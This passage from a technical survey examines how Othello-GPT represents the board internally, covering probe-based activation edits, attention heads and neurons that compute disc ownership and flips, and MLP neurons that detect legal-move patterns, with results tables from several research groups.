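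In the maps Li and colleagues publish for the synthetic model, the high-saliency squares are almost always the ones that make the move legal. In the maps for the championship model, those squares usually stand out too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues think this difference comes from the training data, since strong players consider the whole board when choosing a move and random players do not. That is plausible, but they base the comparison on examples. Their probes were also less accurate on the championship model, so their edits to it may well have been less precise, which could spread the saliency across more squares.

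Hazineh and colleagues made similar maps for moves that were illegal in the current position. Flipping a disc raised a move's score if the flip would make that move legal.

A square can have low saliency even though the network uses it. If D7 is legal because D6 and D5 hold the opponent's discs and D4 holds the player's own, flipping D6 makes the move illegal, but flipping D5 leaves it legal because D6 is then trapped between D7 and D5. Li and colleagues' maps therefore show only the first of several outflanked discs. If a move is legal along two lines, flipping a disc on one leaves it legal along the other, so the map may show nothing. The researchers conclude that the method captures the "and" in the rule (opposing discs *and* the player's own at the end) but misses the "or" between lines.

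### Which layers accept an edit

Li and colleagues edited five consecutive layers because they expected later layers to restore information about the original board. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after layer 4, but the probe's output showed its original color again after layer 5. Once they had repeated the edit at later layers, the original color stopped returning. Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to edit enough layers for the change to work, and they suggest two reasons. Later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, or the network may repair its computation after a disturbance, as language models sometimes do.

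Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that edits worked in the middle layers, mostly early in the game, but had no effect in the last two, where their probe was close to its most accurate. This is evidence against the idea that edits continuing to the last layer work only because the final ones write the new moves more or less directly into the output, without using the board state. If that were so, editing only the last layers should work well.

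Brodjian and colleagues measured this more closely. They trained a small network on ordinary positions only to produce a complete activation vector from a board, then overwrote the stream after a single layer with the vector for the edited board. They scored the result in two ways. The *edit index* covers only squares whose legality the edit changes, and runs from −1 if the output there matches the original board to +1 if it matches the edited one. *Edit fidelity* covers the whole output; 1 is a perfect match, and anything below 0 is worse than no edit. *Probe skill* is the share of errors a probe avoids compared with always guessing a square's most common content.

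| Overwritten after | Probe skill | Edit index | Edit fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.35 | −0.23 | −1.07 |
| Layer 0 | 0.81 | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| Layer 1 | 0.88 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| Layer 2 | 0.93 | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| Layer 3 | 0.95 | +0.57 | 0.51 |
| Layer 4 | 0.97 | +0.81 | 0.62 |
| Layer 5 | 0.97 | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| Layer 6 | 0.98 | +0.22 | −1.03 |
| Layer 7 | 0.98 | +0.16 | −2.08 |

The board gets slightly easier to read with each layer, but overwriting it only helps after layers 3 and 4. In a further experiment, the researchers stopped layers 6 and 7 from drawing on earlier positions in the move list, and the next-move loss rose by only 0.013, from 2.029. It rose by 0.076 when the restriction also covered layer 5, and by more than 0.258 when it covered layer 4 as well. This suggests that an early edit fails because later layers are still collecting information from the real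 moves, and a late one fails because it replaces work the network has already done towards choosing its next move.

Baldwin found the same two layers with a cruder method. Baldwin used the pseudo-inverse of the probe's matrix to calculate an activation vector for the board from a different game, then replaced the real vector with it. Because the probe has only 192 directions, this replacement discards whatever the residual stream held in at least 320 of its 512 dimensions. In about 28,000 tests, illegal moves had the lowest probability when the vector was replaced at layers 3 and 4. The outputs were imperfect, but in the case Baldwin illustrated, they still clearly separated legal from illegal moves.

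A single edit at the right depth is therefore enough, at least in the networks that these three groups trained. Nanda and colleagues worked on the original synthetic model, and it is unclear whether they had to edit several layers because of that network or because of the strength of their edits.

### From a successful edit to a used board

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* concludes from the Othello edits that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. The paper also credits the network with a systematic understanding of the game. The edits support the first conclusion well, though not every further claim one might make. Changing one square produced nearly the right new list of moves thousands of times, which would be hard to explain if the edited direction had nothing to do with that square.

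A successful edit of one square is evidence about that square in that position. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, an edit changed the legality of only 2.12 moves on average, so most of the correct answer stayed the same. Brodjian and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues in their editing tests, also require the edit to change the set of legal moves. Without such a change there would be nothing to measure, but the requirement means that the scores don't cover discs that no current move depends on. The network may represent those discs less accurately, or represent them without using them. Overwriting the whole board tests many squares at once, but only through the moves that are legal in that position.

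Failed edits are also hard to interpret. Brodjian and colleagues tested a game without flips in which a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Colour still determines which moves are legal, and a probe reads the board almost perfectly, yet neither adding probe directions nor following the gradient changed the network's moves correctly. Overwriting the residual stream also failed when they used one map for every stage of the game, but it succeeded, with an edit index of +0.86, when they fitted the map only to the move number at which they made the edit. The network evidently used something equivalent to the board, in a form that the general probe could decode but could not be used to edit. Standard Othello may be unusually easy to edit, and Brodjian and colleagues suggest that its complicated flips leave a network with few simpler substitutes for the board.

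Baldwin had a different problem with players who preferred one corner of the board 80% of the time. A probe identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy, but editing that information never fully reversed the network's preference. The edits also scrambled the probed board state, which then recovered over the following layers. A player who prefers one corner accumulates discs there, so information about the preference is difficult to separate from information about the board.

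Results from chess are mixed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports only a weak causal link between the probed board and the predicted move. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited a chess network successfully. They deleted the piece on the square the network ranked first, and 88.8% of the probability then went to moves that were legal without it, compared with 41.0% before the edit. Random vectors of the same length left the top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the direction of the edit matters, not just its size. Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely improved on no edit. The test is easier than the Othello one, because lowering the score of one square would pass it, while an Othello edit often has to make new moves legal. Davis and Sukthankar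 (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, recommend reducing edit strength exponentially as the move list gets longer.

Even a perfect edit would show little about how the network had worked out the board, because the edit comes after most of that computation and replaces its result. Later layers would respond the same way whether a compact procedure or a bag of heuristics had produced the original board. Their response also does not show how they get from the board to the moves. Researchers have studied that step by removing individual neurons.

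Editing a quantity that the network computes before the board can show how it computes the board. Baldwin trained a probe for whose turn it is and reversed its answer after layer 0. The decoded board did not change immediately, but over the next few layers the network built a new one in which most discs had switched owners, and its predicted moves mostly matched the new board. The new board contained mistakes, and the edit usually failed in the first few moves of a game, but the result shows that the network uses the turn to work out who owns each disc.

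## How the network works out the board from the moves

Othello-GPT computes a nearly complete board within about six layers, however long the list of moves is. Researchers know less about how it does this than about how it then uses the board. According to *othello gpt 1* (2025), most of the circuits known at that time were near the end of the computation.

### The depth limit

A layer can use earlier positions only as the previous layer left them. If the network completes the board for move 19 in layer 5, it can use that board to complete the one for move 20 in layer 6 at the earliest, and the one for move 21 in layer 7. It then has no layer left for move 22. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network would need 60 layers, one for each move of the longest game, to update the board step by step.

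This rules out the design a programmer would probably try first, a component that takes the previous board and the latest move and works out which discs flip. The flips depend on who owned each disc before the move, and so on earlier flips, which the same component would already have had to work out. A transformer cannot feed a component's results back into it, so while the network is still working on the current board, anything it retrieves about earlier boards must also be unfinished.

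The network might fill an unfinished board with likely contents and correct the mistakes in later layers. It could also complete one region before starting the next, but that would waste capacity while the game occupied only one region, and a run of flipped discs can cross regions. This argument is informal, and it doesn't show that every shallow method has to rely on provisional boards, since an exact shallow method exists in principle.

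### Combining moves before applying them

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a transformer can replace a long chain of updates with a much shorter computation. They consider any machine with a finite set of states *Q*, a finite set of inputs, and a fixed rule δ that gives the next state:

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ).

Othello can be described as an automaton whose state is the board and the player to move, and whose inputs are moves. One construction for simulating an automaton with a transformer treats each input as a function from states to states, and combines these functions before applying them to any state. The network composes the functions for neighbouring inputs in pairs, then composes the results in pairs, and so on. Each round doubles the number of moves that one function covers, so six rounds cover 64 moves. For a sequence of length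 *T* and an automaton with |*Q*| states, the construction needs a depth of *O*(log *T*), an embedding dimension of *O*(|*Q*|) and an MLP width of *O*(|*Q*|²), where *O* means that the quantity grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

Six rounds might just fit into eight layers, but the width is out of the question. To store an arbitrary function from states to states, a network needs an entry for every state. In Othello, 60 squares can be empty, black or white, and the four in the centre can be black or white, so there are up to

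3⁶⁰ × 2⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁹

boards. Many of them can never occur in a game, but Othello-GPT's vectors have 512 numbers and its layers have 2,048 neurons. A second theorem removes the dependence on sequence length for a large class of machines, but the depth then grows with |*Q*|² log |*Q*|, which is even worse for Othello.

These theorems cover machines with no helpful structure, but some machines have structure that lets a transformer track them with far fewer layers. Liu and colleagues show that two layers are enough to track a marker that moves left and right along a line with walls at both ends, whatever the line's length. One layer is enough for *parity*, which is whether something has happened an odd or even number of times. Attention adds up the events, and the MLP checks whether the total is odd.

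A disc's colour depends only on its original colour and on whether it has flipped an odd or even number of times. If the network had a complete record of flips, it could work out all the colours almost at once, but it needs the colours to work out the flips.

In experiments, Liu and colleagues found that shallow transformers trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts for a wide variety of such machines, but the shortcuts often failed on inputs unlike the training data. Othello-GPT plausibly learned a shortcut too, but the theory gives little indication of which one.

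### Which squares hold discs

Occupancy is the easy part, because a square that holds a disc never becomes empty again. The network only has to collect the squares in the move list, and Nanda and colleagues found that attention in the first layer does this. They took the embedding of a move, say A4, and multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices:

PLAYED(A4) = Emb[A4] · *V* · *O*.

When the head attends to A4, it adds this vector, up to a scaling factor, to a later stream. If the vector records that A4 is occupied, it should point away from the probe's direction for "A4 is EMPTY". For the best-matching heads, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, where −1 means exactly opposite.

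The probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy on the residual stream before the first attention layer and 98.9% just after it, before any MLP had run. Before attention, the stream contains only the latest move and its place in the move list, so the 76.8% presumably comes from how full the board usually is at that point and which squares tend to fill first.

A working note from the 2024 reverse-engineering project on Othello-GPT, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, traces the same process through individual components. For each playable square, layer 0 has a neuron that fires only when that square is the latest move. Neuron 1442, for example, detects B3 and pushes the residual stream away from "B3 is EMPTY". Head 2 of layer 0 carries the same information forward by one move, and head 3 by two moves. For older moves, the note relies on the heads' general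 attention patterns and does not trace each case.

The embedding already identifies the latest move, so it is unclear why the network needs these neurons. The note suggests that the network has spare capacity and stores the information twice.

### Heads for one player's moves

Many attention heads in Othello-GPT attend to every second move. In layer 0, heads 0, 2 and 7 attend to moves an odd number of places back, which belong to the player about to move, provided nobody has passed. Heads 3 and 6 attend to moves an even number of places back, which belong to the player who has just moved. (The note's summary lists head 5 instead of head 6, but its main text and Nanda and colleagues' results both point to head 6.)

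Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. describe both kinds of head. The names can be confusing because a "MY" head attends to the moves of the player who has just moved, while a MINE disc belongs to the player about to move.

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, found that most of the network's attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves, and that they typically give less weight to earlier moves. Their attention patterns vary little between games, with an average variance of 0.0007 over 200 games. The heads seem to select moves by their distance back in the move list, so an unrecorded pass would leave them attending to the wrong player's moves. This is some evidence that the network relies on whether a move's position in the list is odd or even, as the probe labels do. But few positions follow a pass, so they would barely affect an average over whole games,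 and the low variance doesn't establish what the network does there.

### Copying colours from earlier positions

A disc belongs to whoever made the last move that placed or flipped it. If that move was *k* moves back, counting the latest move as 0, the disc is YOURS when *k* is even and MINE when *k* is odd, again ignoring passes.

To use this rule, the network doesn't have to search for the right move. A fixed pattern of attention would be enough, at least in an idealised case. Suppose the heads of a layer together give weight *w*ₖ to the move *k* places back, and the weights get smaller as *k* grows. Each move that placed or flipped the disc adds its weight to the YOURS side if *k* is even and to the MINE side if *k* is odd. A disc changes hands every time it flips, so these moves come from the two players in turn. If they are *a*, *b*, *c* and so on places back, starting with the most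 recent, the difference between the sides is

*w*ₐ − *w*_b + *w*_c − …

Each term is smaller than the one before it, so the most recent move always decides the result.

Suppose each of a game's first three moves flips the same disc. With weights of 0.5 for the latest move, 0.3 for the one before and 0.2 for the first, YOURS gets 0.7 and MINE gets 0.3. YOURS is correct, because black has just flipped the disc and white is about to move.

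The calculation requires a record of which discs flipped at each earlier move, and the direction for flipped discs, FLIPPED, provides one. Nanda and colleagues found this direction with a linear probe. A step-by-step method would use flips to get from one board to the next, but the network can't work step by step, so they had not expected it to represent flips. They called the direction a hint about the rest of the board circuit.

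Maar proposed that attention heads read from earlier positions whether a disc was MINE, YOURS or FLIPPED, and write its owner into the residual stream at the current position. Maar calls this the Previous Color Circuit. Calculations from the heads' value and output matrices largely fitted this account, and FLIPPED had the largest effect on the colour written of the directions Maar tested. This is better evidence that the network uses its record of flips than the earlier experiment that edited FLIPPED, which may have succeeded partly because that direction overlaps with YOURS. In a further comparison, Maar removed this overlap and found that different heads copy colours in different regions of the board.

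One of Maar's examples concerns the centre square D4 (D3 in Maar's numbering, which starts at 0). Black had flipped the disc there three moves earlier, but the network's estimate one move earlier was still white. In layer 1 of the current position, attention changed the estimate to black, and the flip three moves back had the most influence. The MLP in the same layer then changed it back to white, because white's latest move had flipped the disc again.

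Maar tested how much of the attention layers' work this account covers by reducing their input to four kinds of direction: MINE, YOURS, FLIPPED and the average stream. Over 64,000 games, the probe read the same owner from the resulting attention output as from the real one on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on as many as 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and square. With FLIPPED alone, the overall figure was 76.8%. These figures measure agreement with the network's own attention output, not with the true board, and random choices between two owners would agree about half the time. Maar therefore treats the circuit as a rough approximation of something more complicated.

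Independent support comes from a much smaller Othello network, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention and MLP layer, then traced which earlier features activate a later one. In the position after move 8 of one game, a feature for the contents of six squares drew on three moves. One attention head carried over a disc's owner from move 6 without changing the label, because the same player made moves 6 and 8. Another head carried over the owners of three discs from move 7 and swapped their labels. The third contribution came from move 8 itself, where an earlier MLP had already registered a flip.

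These three contributions explain only a small share of the feature's activation, although most of the other contributions had similar meanings. He et al. do not claim that the circuits they traced hold for every input. They suspect that copying inevitably brings in outdated boards. Later boards and records of flips usually compensate for these, but when they don't, the network might choose an illegal move.

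### A neuron that detects flips

Copying gives the network each disc's owner before the latest move. The network must then work out which discs that move flipped, which seems to happen mainly in the MLP layers. In the small network, He and colleagues traced one flip to three features of the first attention layer. These features represented the last three moves, which had placed a white, a black and a white disc in a line. The second layer's MLP combined these features like a logical AND and marked the middle disc as flipped.

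In the original Othello-GPT, the best-documented case is neuron 421 of layer 1, or L1N421. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note from the 2024 project, states its rule roughly as follows:

if the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as YOURS.

A4 lies on the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 continue inward from it in a straight line. If the move at A4 outflanks discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, the player who made it owns the discs on all three squares afterwards, and the opponent moves next. The rule needs no test of whether D4 is occupied, because D4 is a centre square and always holds a disc. The rule does not include who owned the discs before the move.

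In the note's first example, A4 is the sixth move. After layer 0, the probe gives about equal probabilities to C4 being MINE and YOURS, and after layer 1 it correctly predicts YOURS. Attention in layer 1 contributes +0.19 along the "C4 is MINE" direction, and the MLP contributes −0.77. Neuron L1N421 accounts for about 37% of the change, and about 60% of its activation comes from A4 being the latest move, so the link from A4 to C4 through this neuron explains 20% to 25% of the change. Two more neurons, which also push several squares on this line towards YOURS, contribute another 30%.

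The network can also switch the rule off. If B4 is empty when a player moves to A4, neuron 377 in layer 0 fires and inhibits L1N421. If B4 has already been played, three attention heads carry a negative signal from its position in the move list and stop neuron 377 from firing. There must be a similar test for C4, since L1N421 also did not fire in the one test game where C4 was empty, but the note does not trace it.

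In 13 of the 50 test games, the move at A4 left B4 or C4 either empty or held by the player about to move (MINE). In six of these, one of the squares was empty, and L1N421 correctly did not fire. In the other seven, both squares held discs but at least one was MINE, and the neuron fired anyway. If A4 occurs in all 50 games, as the note implies, the neuron fired in 44, and its firing was correct for both squares in 37 of those, or 84%.

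The next table shows what happened to the squares it got wrong. "Uncertain" means that the probe gave neither owner a probability above 0.8.

| Move in its game | Square | Wrong after layer | Uncertain after layer | Right from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | B4 | 0 | 1–2 | 3 |
| 12 | C4 | none | 0–2 | 3 |
| 26 | B4 and C4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 36 | C4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 41 | C4 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 51 | C4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
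| 55 | C4 | none | 0–2 | 3 |
| 58 | C4 | 0 | 1–2 | 3 |

At move 26, for instance, A4 was legal along another line, and B4 and C4 belonged to the player about to move. The estimates for B4 and C4 were wrong after layer 2, uncertain after layer 3 and right after layer 4.

L1N421 is probably not the only cause of these delays. Two of the squares were already wrong after layer 0, before the neuron could have had any effect, and C4 in the game with A4 at move 41 was correct after layer 1 even though the neuron had misfired. Other components apparently make similar mistakes. The note also doesn't compare these squares with ones the neuron doesn't affect, or trace what corrects the errors. Attention in layers 2 and 3 could bring in information about who owned the discs earlier, which would allow later neurons to detect that the line had not flipped.

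The rule makes sense at this point in the network because, by layer 1, the stream records almost perfectly which squares hold discs, but less reliably who owns them. L1N421 uses the more reliable information, and its output is usually right. The depth limit leads us to expect provisional results of this kind. The rule is also tied to particular squares. A network that relied on such rules throughout would need a great many of them, since the rule for A4 is of no use for a move at H2.

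### Estimates that change from layer to layer

The researchers in the 2024 project also applied a single linear probe to the stream after every layer. The probe's probabilities for individual squares often rose and fell between layers 0 and 4, then mostly settled around layer 5. This pattern is expected if the network adds up many rules that are each sometimes wrong. The researchers trained the probe only on layer 6, so some of the movement may come from a poor fit at other layers. This effect is probably small, since Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on different layers have similar directions.

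The researchers' best guess was that the network computes the board with a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a single succinct algorithm.

A compact method could in fact produce the same ups and downs. Suppose each layer first retrieves the owners of discs from earlier positions, then uses them to test which discs the latest move flipped, and leaves an improved record for the next layer. The procedure is short, yet it passes through many wrong boards on the way to the right one. Maar found that after each layer the board is very accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse, which would fit such a procedure, because later positions depend on longer chains of flips. It would fit many other methods too. (Whether a large set of local rules running in parallel can itself count as an algorithm is partly a matter of definition.)

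The network sometimes finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final output step after each layer to find the first layer at which its top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, this layer often came before the first one at which the probe showed a fully correct board, and it did so more often as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required the probe to be right about only 90% of the squares, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

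Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict them, such as whether a square is empty and surrounded by certain discs. The network still uses its internal board at that stage. When Nanda and colleagues edited that board after move 30, the average error of the network's predictions against the edited board was 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an edit.

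The final MLP normally receives the stream built up by layers 0 to 6, plus the output of layer 7's attention. When Maar replaced the built-up stream with the one from after layer 0, the top-ranked move was illegal in only 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% normally. Attention can read the current sequence position as well as earlier ones, so the fully computed board state may reach the final MLP through attention. The final MLP seems not to need some of what the middle layers leave in the stream.

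### A failed account of the flips

Maar also tried to explain how the MLP layers find flips in general. In the D4 example, a single neuron, L1N1411, marked the disc as flipped. Its weights suggest that it fires when the disc on C3 is YOURS and the latest move is F6, G7 or H8, further along the same diagonal. The only other square on that side of D4 is E5, which is in the centre, where nobody can play, so the neuron seems to cover every way of trapping D4 against C3 from that side.

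Maar then defined a rule for each combination of end square, direction and number of discs to flip, and matched neurons to rules. A neuron matched a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. Most rules had few or no matching neurons, but some had a great many, especially in later layers.

For the main test, Maar worked out which rules applied to a given move, kept the neurons matched to those rules, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the account was correct, the remaining neurons should still have marked the right discs as flipped. They did no better than a baseline with every neuron averaged, except in later layers, where many neurons had been kept. The setup did work for neuron L1N1411.

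Maar regards this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. Maar also mentions that the rules were of a very specific kind, that the matching criterion could have been stricter, and that the code may contain a bug.

The result counts most heavily against a simple version of the heuristics hypothesis, in which each flip has its own neurons and the other neurons don't matter. L1N421 doesn't fit that version either, because it responds to a move and two occupied squares whether or not anything has flipped, and it depends on another neuron to keep it silent when B4 is empty. If many neurons work like this, correct flips depend on a balance of rules that support and cancel one another, and keeping only the rules that match a true flip would upset that balance. But a hypothesis that allows so much cancelling is harder to test one neuron at a time.

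## How the network gets from the board to legal moves

Maar's search for neurons that detect flips, in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, was mostly unsuccessful, but searches for neurons that detect legal moves have been much more successful. In the second half of the network, hundreds of neurons fire almost exactly when a move to a particular square is legal along certain lines, and researchers can list the squares that each neuron depends on.

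### The number of patterns

A legal-move pattern needs one of the player's own discs after the run of opposing ones. If *d* squares lie beyond the empty square in some direction, the run can be from 1 to *d* − 1 discs long, so there are *d* − 1 patterns in that direction (and none if *d* is 0). From A1, seven squares lie along each of the row, column and diagonal, which gives six patterns in each direction and 18 in total. Adding up all eight directions for every square gives the following counts.

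| Squares | Number of squares | Patterns per square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Other edge squares | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Second ring from the edge | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Third ring | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| Centre | 4 | 19 | 76 |
| All | 64 | | 1,036 |

Players can't move to the four centre squares, so only 960 of the patterns can occur in a game. The 2024 reverse-engineering project on Othello-GPT uses a total of 1,036 and doesn't explain how it treated the centre. It also gives 15 to 18 patterns per square, which is correct only for the 60 playable squares.

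A network with 16,384 MLP neurons can easily represent 960 patterns, but it has to learn each one separately. This is because a neuron's weights refer to fixed directions in the residual stream, so a neuron that reads C1, D2 and E3 can't detect the same shape elsewhere on the board.

### What one neuron can detect

Write [C1 EMPTY] for a number that is 1 when C1 is empty and 0 when it is not, and likewise for other squares. A neuron that computes

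[C1 EMPTY] + [D2 YOURS] + [E3 MINE] − 2

gets a positive result only if all three conditions hold. It therefore fires when the player can move to C1 by trapping D2 against E3. Neuron 1393 of layer 5 seems to do roughly this. It turned up in the exploratory work that led to the MINE/YOURS labels, where it first looked like a neuron that wanted one pair of colours on odd moves and the opposite pair on even moves. The match is not perfect. The directions of the board probe account for about 64% of the neuron's input, so it must read other things as well.

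One neuron can also cover two lengths of run in the same direction. For example,

3[C1 EMPTY] + 3[D2 YOURS] + 2[E3 MINE] + [E3 YOURS] + [F4 MINE] − 7

is positive if D2 is trapped against E3, or if D2 and E3 are both trapped against F4, and in no other case.

A neuron that reads only the contents of squares can't exactly detect captures along two different lines. Suppose it had to fire when C1 can trap D2 against E3 on the diagonal, and also when C1 can trap C2 against C3 on the column. Take one position with D2 YOURS, E3 MINE and both column squares empty, and another with C2 YOURS, C3 MINE and both diagonal squares empty. C1 is legal in both. Now swap the contents of E3 and of C2 between the two positions. One position then has YOURS on D2 and C2, and the other has MINE on E3 and C3, so C1 is no longer legal along either line in either position. But the neuron's weighted sums for the two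 positions still add up to the same total, so they can't both be above the firing threshold before the swap and both below it afterward. The network therefore needs separate neurons for the two lines, or an earlier layer that has already combined some of the conditions.

These calculations are idealised, but they suggest that the second stage should contain many neurons, each tied to one target square and usually to one line, and that each neuron should add its output to the score of its target square.

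### Pattern neurons

The 2024 project treated each MLP neuron as a classifier that fires when its activation exceeds a threshold, then compared when it fired with groups of legal-move patterns on 60,000 board positions. A neuron matched a group if it fired in nearly all positions containing at least one of the group's patterns and in almost none of the others. The researchers found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99.

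The search counted only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal. Without this condition, it would have included neurons that are active at every move of every game. Almost every position contains some legal move, so an always-active neuron is an excellent detector of whether at least one pattern is present, but it is uninformative.

These single-move neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 cover 75.2% of all patterns at an F1 above 0.99. Counting all neurons with an F1 above 0.9 raises the coverage to 90.6%. If both percentages are shares of 1,036 patterns, including 76 that can never occur, the coverage of the 960 possible patterns is about 81% and 98%.

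Coverage of this kind shows that some neuron responds to a pattern, but not that the network relies on that neuron. To test this, the researchers ablated the pattern neurons one at a time in games that contained the relevant patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the target move by 1.5% on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03%. (These must be percentage points, because a 1.5-point loss spread over the 59 other squares is about 0.03 points each.) Layers 0 to 2 contained no significant number of pattern neurons.

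Removing a neuron that almost perfectly detects the target square's pattern lowers the probability of a move there specifically, but only slightly. With ten legal moves, each should have a probability of 10%, and the target move still has about 8.5% after the neuron is removed. Other neurons presumably respond to the same pattern, and in some positions the move is also legal along another line.

### Suppression in the last layer

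Layer 7 also has pattern neurons, but ablating them raises the probability of the target move by 15% on average. Their output weights are consistent with this, since nearly all of them point strongly against the score of the move whose patterns they detect. The network first promotes a legal move and then lowers its score in the last layer.

The project attributes this to training on random games, where the network's best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Neurons that each detect one line and add up their outputs will not produce equal probabilities. If each line adds 2 to a move's score, a move that is legal along two lines is *e*² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as a move that is legal along one. The network has to remove this excess, and a neuron in the last layer that subtracts from the score of a strongly promoted move would do so. The correction need not be large, since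 with ten equally likely legal moves, raising one from 10% to 25% takes an increase of only about 1.1 in its score.

This is plausible but still a hypothesis. If it is right, the suppression should be strongest for moves that are legal along several lines, which the 15% average can't show. One could also look for the same neurons in the championship model, where equal probabilities are not the target because good players make some legal moves much more often than others.

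### Neurons that track the move number

Some neurons, such as neuron 18 of layer 0, depend more on how far the game has progressed than on which moves were played. The 2024 project calls them clock neurons and found signs that they respond to the part of the input that marks a move's position in the sequence.

The researchers suspect that these neurons raise or lower the scores of whole groups of squares. Edge and corner squares can't be legal in the first few moves, because no discs are near them yet, but they are often legal late in the game. A network could therefore improve its predictions using the move number alone.

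If that is their purpose, it is a shortcut in the strict sense, because whether a move is legal depends only on the board and the player to move, not on the move number. However, the project did not establish what the neurons do. They could also serve the first stage. Attention takes a weighted average over the earlier moves, so each move's contribution tends to shrink as the list gets longer, and a signal for the number of moves would help later neurons compensate.

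### From neurons to written rules

The 2024 project looked for a kind of neuron specified in advance. Singh and colleagues instead tested whether a short rule could predict when each neuron fires. They used regression decision trees, each of which is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that leads to a number.

They described each position by 320 yes-or-no features. Of these, 192 give the contents of the squares (64 squares with three options each), 64 give the latest move, and 64 give the squares that have just flipped. For each neuron, they trained a tree on 6,000 games to predict its activation. The trees have a depth of four, so each prediction rests on at most four questions, and a tree has at most 16 end points. They scored a tree by

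*R*² = 1 − (variance the tree leaves unexplained) / (total variance of the activation),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a tree that does no better than the neuron's average.

The method turns a tree into a rule by splitting its end points into "on" and "off" at the value that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. The answers that lead to each "on" end point form a list of conditions joined by AND, and the neuron's full rule joins these lists by OR. A clean-up step merges conditions, so that "E3 is not YOURS and not EMPTY" becomes "E3 is MINE". Searching for a pattern, such as C1 EMPTY, D2 YOURS and E3 MINE, then returns all the neurons whose rules it satisfies.

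In layer 5, the trees reached an *R*² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Neurons that the trees predict this well are most common in layers 5 and 6. Trees did better than a linear regression restricted to a few features, as expected if the neurons respond to combinations of squares rather than individual squares. Singh and colleagues also trained trees on the board that probes read out from the network, and these did about as well as the trees trained on the true board. This similarity was almost certain because the two boards agree on more than 99% of squares.

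A rule for when a neuron fires doesn't describe what the neuron does. Of the four neurons whose decision trees best match "G2 has just flipped", two write "G2 is YOURS" into the residual stream when they fire, and the other two do something else connected with G2.

### Replacing neurons with their rules

If the trees describe the neurons well, the network should still work when the trees take over. Singh and colleagues replaced every neuron with an *R*² above 0.7 by the output of its tree, working through the layers from the front or from the back. They left out layer 7, which in their view tidies up the output and does not follow simple rules. (The 2024 project did find neurons in layer 7 that match patterns closely, so some of that layer may be simpler than this suggests.)

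The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy, and its output probabilities changed little. When the researchers removed the same neurons, or fixed them at their average activation, performance dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. So the network relies on these neurons, and the trees capture most of what they contribute.

The test is easier to pass than it may sound, so it does not show that the rules alone can play Othello. The trees received the true board, so mistakes in the network's own representation of the board could not affect the replaced neurons. The network also kept all the neurons that the trees could not explain, and these may have made up for some of the trees' errors.

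### Removing the neurons for one line

Singh and colleagues also ran a more specific test of whether the rules correctly identify which line a neuron responds to. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal towards the centre and one along a row or column. They randomly chose one as the target and the other as the control, then set to zero the neurons whose rules fit the target pattern. Using 500 test games, they compared positions in which only the target pattern was present with positions in which only the control pattern was. If the rules are right, the network's probability for the square should fall much more in the first group.

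| Effect on the square's probability | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Share falling below 10% of original | 0.287 | 0.094 | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share falling below 5% of original | 0.191 | 0.062 | 0.239 | 0.040 |
| Share falling below 1% of original | 0.058 | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

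The result was clearest for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4 block, where the effect on the strictest measure was about ten times as large for the target pattern as for the control (0.077 against 0.0076). The 12 playable squares next to the centre gave weaker results, which the researchers attribute to neurons that those squares share.

How specific the neurons look depends a lot on the measure. The average drop in probability was only twice as large for the target as for the control, so at least some of the ablated neurons also help when the square is legal along the other line. The effect was also far from complete, since even among the 48 outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the target positions.

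Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms. They may well be, but part of the shortfall could come from the test. They separated the target line from the control line but describe no such filter for the other six directions. In some positions the square was presumably also legal along a third line, so the network correctly kept predicting it.

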